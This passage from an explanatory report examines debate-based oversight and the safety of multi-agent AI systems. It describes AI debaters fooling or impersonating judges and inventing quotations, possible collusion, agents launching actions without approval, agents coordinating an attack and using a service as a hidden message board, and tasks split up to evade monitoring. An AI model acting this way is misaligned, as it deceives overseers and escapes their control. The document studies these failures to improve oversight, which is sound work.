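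Bob also learned to fool the judge. In early trials without a word limit, he won almost every time by writing at great length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but also left him less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solutions. Letting Alice reply partly offset the damage.

Debate can also help a judge without any training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added a critic to five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, on coding and logic problems. The judge's score rose by 7 to 16 points in three pairings and did not change significantly in the other two. A second round of argument made no measurable difference. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its objections instead of summarising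 them. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but developers can test for both conditions before they rely on a critic.

The evidence on human judges is encouraging but modest. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people. Participants chose between two statements about little-known scientific topics, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. It did not improve when a single AI consultant argued for one statement instead. But the debate group started out below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and with roughly a hundred people per experiment, its final accuracy isn't clearly above that level, so debate may mainly have undone false beliefs.

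Among the AI judges in the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85 to 90 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from about 85 to 79 per cent, though that drop could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also let panels of judges discuss the debates. In panels of similar AI judges, judges in the minority abandoned right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones.

Weak judges may do better when AIs collaborate than when they compete. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a method in which two AI consultants work through their disagreements step by step. The weakest judges scored 6.3 points higher with this method than with debate, while two stronger groups scored 3.7 and 2.8 points lower. These figures come from a single pair of consultants. Consultants who try to agree might agree on something false, which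 the zero-sum payoffs of debate are designed to prevent.

In the experiments by Kenton, Elasky, Carro and their colleagues, the debaters exchanged a few statements and did not repeatedly split a claim into smaller ones, so the results don't show whether prover-estimator debate would prevent obfuscation in practice.

### Do the assumptions hold?

In all three designs, somebody has to estimate or set the payoffs. The experts in Los Angeles could say how much an attack would harm the airport, but they had to guess what an attacker wanted. If the second target in the patrol example were really worth 6 to the attacker instead of 3, guarding the first target two-thirds of the time would let the attacker gain 4, while dividing the time equally would limit the gain to 3. A company that can review only some of its agents' actions also has to guess, because it doesn't know what a misbehaving agent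 would value. In debate the designer sets the payoffs, but they reward a debater for winning the judge's vote even when the debater is wrong.

Game theorists also usually assume common knowledge, meaning that each player knows the rules, knows that the others know them, and so on. But a defender often doesn't know whether the attacker has watched the patrol. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) describes this as a dilemma, because the best patrol may be different in each case.

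If a game has several equilibria, we can't tell from the game alone what the players will do. Dable-Heath and colleagues avoid this by calling a system corrigible only if its game has a single equilibrium, but they accept that other games may have more. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have a stronger result. Under their assumptions, the prover answers almost all questions correctly in every equilibrium of the type they study. Training still has to reach one of these equilibria, and the self-play that produced KataGo did not reach an equilibrium in Go. Kenton and colleagues saw no clear sign that Alice and Bob were cycling through the same strategies, but they mainly compared versions from nearby points in training.

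Zero-sum payoffs should prevent collusion between two debaters who care only about winning, because the debaters have nothing to gain jointly within a debate. But some of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face helped others even though this meant giving up their own chances of passing, and two copies of one model might similarly overlook each other's errors. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, Bob often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, so training with opposed rewards seems to reduce this kind of leniency. A model that intended to collude could still compete normally in training and collude only in a case that mattered.

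### Payoffs or wording?

Game theory predicts behaviour from payoffs, so it would be a poor guide to language models if they responded mainly to the game's description. In Liu and colleagues' stag hunt, the models' choices broadly matched simple rules for choosing stag when enough other players seem likely to choose it. But the payoffs and the story were the same in every run, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which models showed some strategic skill but also changed their behaviour with the context of the game. The pricing agents that Fish and colleagues studied were also sensitive to wording.

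Training can make an agent's rewards matter more than its instructions. Kenton and colleagues told Alice to give wrong answers, but after enough training she ignored this and solved the problems about as well as usual. They also told Bob to confirm correct solutions, but rewarded him when the judge rejected them. He raised the same petty objections as when they told him to attack every solution. The rewards overrode both the harmful instruction and the honest one. Developers who train agents with rewards should therefore expect the rewards to affect behavior more than the instructions do. The wording of instructions may matter a great deal for a model that has had no such training.

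### Worst cases without rational opponents

Proponents of these methods can reply that a safety guarantee doesn't require the opponent to be rational or even to follow payoffs. In the patrol example, the defender loses 10 if the first target is attacked while unguarded and 2 if the second is. Guarding the first target five-sixths of the time limits the average loss to 1.67, whatever the attacker wants or knows. Steering the attacker to the second target would reduce the loss to 1.33 if the attacker behaved as predicted, but raise it to 3.33 if the attacker chose the first target anyway. The honest prover's guarantee likewise holds against every possible estimator.

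This is a good reply to the objection that language models aren't rational players. But the guarantee covers only the moves included in the game. A guarantee for a patrol strategy for two terminals doesn't cover an attack on the car park, and the proofs about debate assume that the judge answers the final, simple question correctly. Alice broke that kind of assumption when she learned to impersonate the judge.

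The reply also doesn't work for the off-switch game, where the agent accepts shutdown because it believes the person's decisions are usually good. An agent that prepared for the worst case would have to assume that the person always chooses the more harmful option, so it would never ask the person.

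## Testing a group of agents rather than each agent

Safety does not compose, meaning that a group of agents can be unsafe even when each of its members is safe. This happens even in very simple cases, but developers who test agents one at a time assume that safe agents will form a safe group.

### Safe parts, unsafe whole

Suppose one agent can read a company's payroll records but can't send anything outside the company. Another can email anyone but can't read the records. Neither can leak salaries alone, but together they can if the first passes the records to the second. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves a general version of this and shows that the smallest case involves three capabilities, which here are reading the records, emailing outsiders and leaking salaries. A tester who checks each capability separately will miss the leak.

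Attackers have already exploited this gap. Anderson recounts how the hacking group GTG-1002 had Claude split a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks, which other Claude agents then carried out. Anthropic disclosed the campaign in November 2025. Its monitoring systems had failed to recognise the tasks as parts of an attack.

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, show that no general method can prove whether an agent that writes and runs code is safe, so developers can't rely on such a method to replace testing for a whole group. Suppose an agent runs an ordinary program and then, if that program ever finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether this agent is dangerous requires predicting whether the first program finishes, and no method can do that for every program. If memory and running time are limited, a general method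 exists, but the problem is among the hardest in PSPACE, so the method could take impractically long. Developers may still be able to prove that a particular agent with a short list of permitted actions is safe. For agents with more freedom, they have to rely on tests and on limits that ordinary software enforces.

### Agents that would each ask permission

In the off-switch game, an agent that is unsure what a person wants often does better by asking than by acting. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) extends the game to several agents that choose at the same time. Each can act, ask the person or switch itself off. They all receive the same payoff but may disagree about what it will be.

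An agent is individually corrigible if, when all the others are off, it does at least as well by asking as by acting or switching off. A group is corrigible if it meets two conditions, which consider only equilibria without randomising:

- it is an equilibrium for every agent to ask;
- in every equilibrium, each agent does at least as well by asking as by doing anything else.

In the main example, a firm has two advertising campaigns, each with its own agent, and one marketing manager who oversees both. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the firm earns 40 per cent of what the first would earn alone plus 60 per cent of what the second would. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48, both with a standard deviation of 1. The manager knows the true figures but makes mistakes, and would approve a single campaign worth 1 only 73 per cent of the time.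 The table shows what each agent expects the firm to earn, with agent 1's estimate first.

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 asks | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 asks | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Two agents can each ask a manager to approve a campaign or launch it without approval. When the other agent is off, each expects a payoff of 0.49 from asking and 0.48 from launching, so both are individually corrigible. But if both ask, agent 1 can raise its expected payoff from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching instead. Agent 2 then expects 0.03 from asking and 0.10 from launching, so it launches too. The only equilibrium is for both to launch. If an agent asks, the manager could run only the other agent's campaign, which the asking agent expects to lose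 money. It can prevent this by launching its own campaign.

This result depends on the manager making mistakes. If the manager always chose the most profitable option, neither agent could expect to do better than it would by asking. The incentive to launch without approval is also small, so a penalty of 0.1 for doing so would make asking an agent's best response whatever the other did. The firm could also remove the agents' power to override the manager.

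Corrigibility does compose when the joint payoff is the sum of the separate payoffs, because neither campaign then affects the other's value. But a small interaction between the campaigns' payoffs can prevent this. With the same uncertainty and the same manager, an agent prefers to ask only if it expects its action to add between −0.5 and 0.5. Suppose it expects its campaign to add 0.4, plus a bonus of 0.15 if both campaigns run. If it thinks the other campaign will run, it expects to add 0.55, so it launches without asking.

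In an earlier version of the work, Agrawal and colleagues used two nations' cyber-defence agents to illustrate a different failure. Each agent scores 6 if both ask their governments first and 3 if both act immediately. If only one acts immediately, it scores 4 and the other scores 2. This is a stag hunt, in which an agent should ask if it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that the other will ask. A believable promise to ask could therefore prevent the failure, but it wouldn't in the advertising example, because agent 1 would gain by breaking the promise.

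These models assume that agents can't communicate or learn from one another, and that each knows the other's beliefs. They show that testing each agent's willingness to ask isn't enough, but they can't predict how often real groups will resist correction.

### Organisations that behave worse than their members

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with a single agent running on the same model. In ten tasks, a simulated consultancy advised clients on problems such as how to raise a bank's profits. The researchers based these tasks on cases where US regulators had accused companies of harming the public. In two other tasks, a software team built a news recommender and a system for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

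With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations did better than a single agent on business goals but worse on ethics. For the consultancy, ethics meant following the principles Anthropic publishes for Claude. The single agent's ethics score was 2.92 points higher on a scale from 1 to 7. This was partly because single agents refused more often, but the gap was still 2.27 points when the researchers left out all refusals. A language model did the scoring, and human raters who judged 74 of the proposals also rated the organisations' work as less ethical.

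Shen et al. traced the gap to how the organisations worked. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, contributed without considering ethics. When other agents raised concerns by email, their colleagues ignored them and then stopped writing to them. In one software run, an agent proposed an approach that maximised misinformation. The agent that reviewed it had written a more balanced algorithm but approved the proposal anyway.

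The ethics gap shrank in some tasks with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. On a scale from 0 to 1, it fell from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy and almost disappeared in the sepsis task. In the news task, both the single agent and the organisation improved, but the gap between them stayed at 0.14. Two OpenAI models showed no consistent gap, and one of them scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone.

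So a group can behave worse than its members would alone, but this doesn't happen with every model or task. The experiment can't separate the effect of dividing the work from the effect of messages between agents, because the organisations differed from the single agent in both ways.

### Four roles of interaction

Yang and colleagues distinguish four ways in which interaction between agents can contribute to a security failure. Each calls for a different comparison.

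| Role of interaction | Example | Comparison that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited | An agent obeys instructions hidden in a web page, whether or not it has colleagues | One agent and a group fail about equally often |
| Amplified | Colleagues repeat those instructions, so more agents obey them | One agent sometimes fails, but a group fails more often or does more damage |
| Created by combination | Two agents leak the payroll records | Neither agent can cause the failure alone, but the two together can |
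| Defined only for groups | Sellers collude on prices | The group stays the same while the tester changes one relation, such as access to a private channel |

One count covered 44 works whose main contribution was to evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. Of these, 21 studied failures that a single agent might also show, but only six of the 21 ran a single agent for comparison. Another count covered 36 works that studied failures with no meaningful single-agent version, and only 12 of them varied the relation between agents that they were studying. The rest may show that an attack works on a group, but not whether the interaction between agents matters.

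The scores are also hard to compare. Thirteen works measured an attack success rate, but they counted different events. Suppose a run contains ten messages, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of fooling its recipient, and one success is enough for the attack to succeed. The success rate is then 10 per cent per message but about 65 per cent per run, so a tester has to state which event the rate counts.

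Many evaluations recorded the whole run, but only one reconstructed which events depended on which. A record might show that one agent received a false message and another later made a payment, without showing that the message led to the payment. Yang and colleagues recommend replaying the run without the suspected step, which here is the message. If the payment still happens, the message wasn't necessary for it.

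### A worked test

A test can separate the effect of messages from the effects of group size and extra computation. Suppose a company wants to know whether five agents can safely process supplier invoices. It runs three arrangements on the same invoices, each with a total budget of 500,000 tokens:

- one agent uses the whole budget;
- five agents use 100,000 tokens each, can't communicate, and decide by majority vote;
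- five agents have the same budgets and the same voting rule, but can exchange messages.

The company then repeats the test with a hostile participant that tries to get a false invoice approved. In each of the two groups, the hostile participant replaces one of the five agents. A single agent works alone, so the company puts the hostile participant's messages among the agent's documents. The invented scores below are the percentage of runs in which the company pays every genuine invoice and no false one.

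| Arrangement | No hostile participant | One hostile participant | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 80 | 74 | 6 |
| Five agents without messages | 84 | 80 | 4 |
| Five agents with messages | 88 | 66 | 22 |

Messages raise the score by 4 points when everyone is honest and lower it by 14 when one member is hostile. The interaction effect is the difference between the losses with and without messages:

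(88 − 66) − (84 − 80) = 18 points

Messages therefore add 18 points to the damage done by a hostile member. The company would miss this if it compared only one honest agent, at 80, with the full group under attack, at 66. That 14-point drop combines a gain of 4 from using five agents, another gain of 4 from messages and a loss of 22 from the attack.

The company can use the same figures to decide whether to allow messages. If a share *h* of runs includes a hostile member, messages help on average when

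4(1 − *h*) > 14*h*, which means *h* < 22 per cent

This treats all failures as equally costly. If a false payment costs much more than a late one, the company should allow messages only at a lower value of *h*.

With 100 independent runs of each arrangement, the standard error of the interaction effect would be about 8 points, so an effect of 18 points would be just over two standard errors from zero. Running each arrangement 400 times would halve the standard error. The company should also train the hostile agent against the finished group and test it in different positions, since a bad controller can do far more damage than a bad ordinary member. The company also needs to check that the agents without messages can't communicate some other way, because OpenAI's agents used a software service as a message board.

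### What developers test

Developers publish few tests of how agents behave as a group. In August 2026, Anderson found only two kinds of multi-agent evaluation in system cards, the documents developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks. One was basic tests of multi-agent capabilities in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, and the other was Vending-Bench Arena. Developers may run other tests without publishing them.

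Anderson accepts that tests on one agent might in theory reveal the same bad behaviour, but such tests can't show how a large group would develop. They can also miss the risk that many agents fail together. Suppose each of 1,000 agents misbehaves on one day in 1,000. If their failures are independent, an average of one agent misbehaves each day. If something in their shared code affects them all, they might all behave well for 999 days and misbehave on the next. Tests on single agents would find the same failure rate in both cases.

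Anderson therefore objects to safety arguments that rely only on evidence that models have no consistent hostile goal. Something that all the agents encounter while working could still turn them hostile together. This is a good reason to test many agents in a shared environment, though a test can include only the triggers someone has thought of.

### Who can control the group

A company can test and repair a whole group only if it controls every member. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, divides deployments by how much governance the agents share.

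When one organisation governs all the agents, as in an insurer's internal system for processing claims, it can apply controls to the whole system. When several organisations share a platform, they agree on common rules, but none can control the whole system alone. Open environments, such as the public internet, have no central authority. Reid and colleagues consider two options for these environments. An organisation can lock down what its agent may do, or it can let a general-purpose agent take part under rules that several independent bodies maintain. They advise organisations to work out which of the three situations they are in before choosing controls or deciding whether to deploy.

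Securing the individual agent seems the better default in an open environment. A company can't reproduce every unfamiliar agent its own will meet, so a good score in its group test would be weak evidence about what happens outside the test.

### What the main controls cost and miss

Identity checks are easy inside one company, which already knows what agents it runs. Between companies, somebody has to issue identities, confirm who owns them and withdraw them when an agent misbehaves. Even a perfect check shows only who an agent is, and OpenAI's agents didn't need false identities to organise their attack on Hugging Face.

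Limits on authority probably give the most protection for the effort when one company runs all the agents, because ordinary software can enforce them even if an agent misbehaves. But separate limits on each agent wouldn't stop the payroll leak. The limit has to apply to the data wherever it goes, so that no agent can email salary information outside the company, regardless of how the agent got it. This may block legitimate work, such as sending figures to an accountant. Yang and colleagues warn that such controls work best when all relevant information passes through the checking software, and that they may fail when an agent rewords the information.

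Arbitration settles disputes between agents with conflicting instructions, but it can take a lot of human time. If a company's 200 agents each raise three disputes a day and a person needs five minutes to settle each one, the company needs 50 hours of work a day. A fixed order of priority could settle most cases and leave only the unusual ones to a person. Companies can settle disputes between their agents this way only if they agree in advance on the order of priority or the arbitrator. On the open internet, an agent may have nobody to appeal to.

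Recovery is the least tested of these controls. Removing a hostile agent leaves its false notes in shared memory, and Yang and colleagues point out that any permissions it passed on may remain too. Restoring a backup is simpler than tracing and reversing each change, but if the company discovers the problem after three days, restoring the backup also erases three days of legitimate work.

The invoice test could also measure recovery. The company would replace the hostile agent with an honest one halfway through and let the group continue. If the group recovered fully, its score should return to 88 per cent. If the score reached only 75 per cent, the 13-point gap would measure the damage that remained after the hostile agent was replaced.
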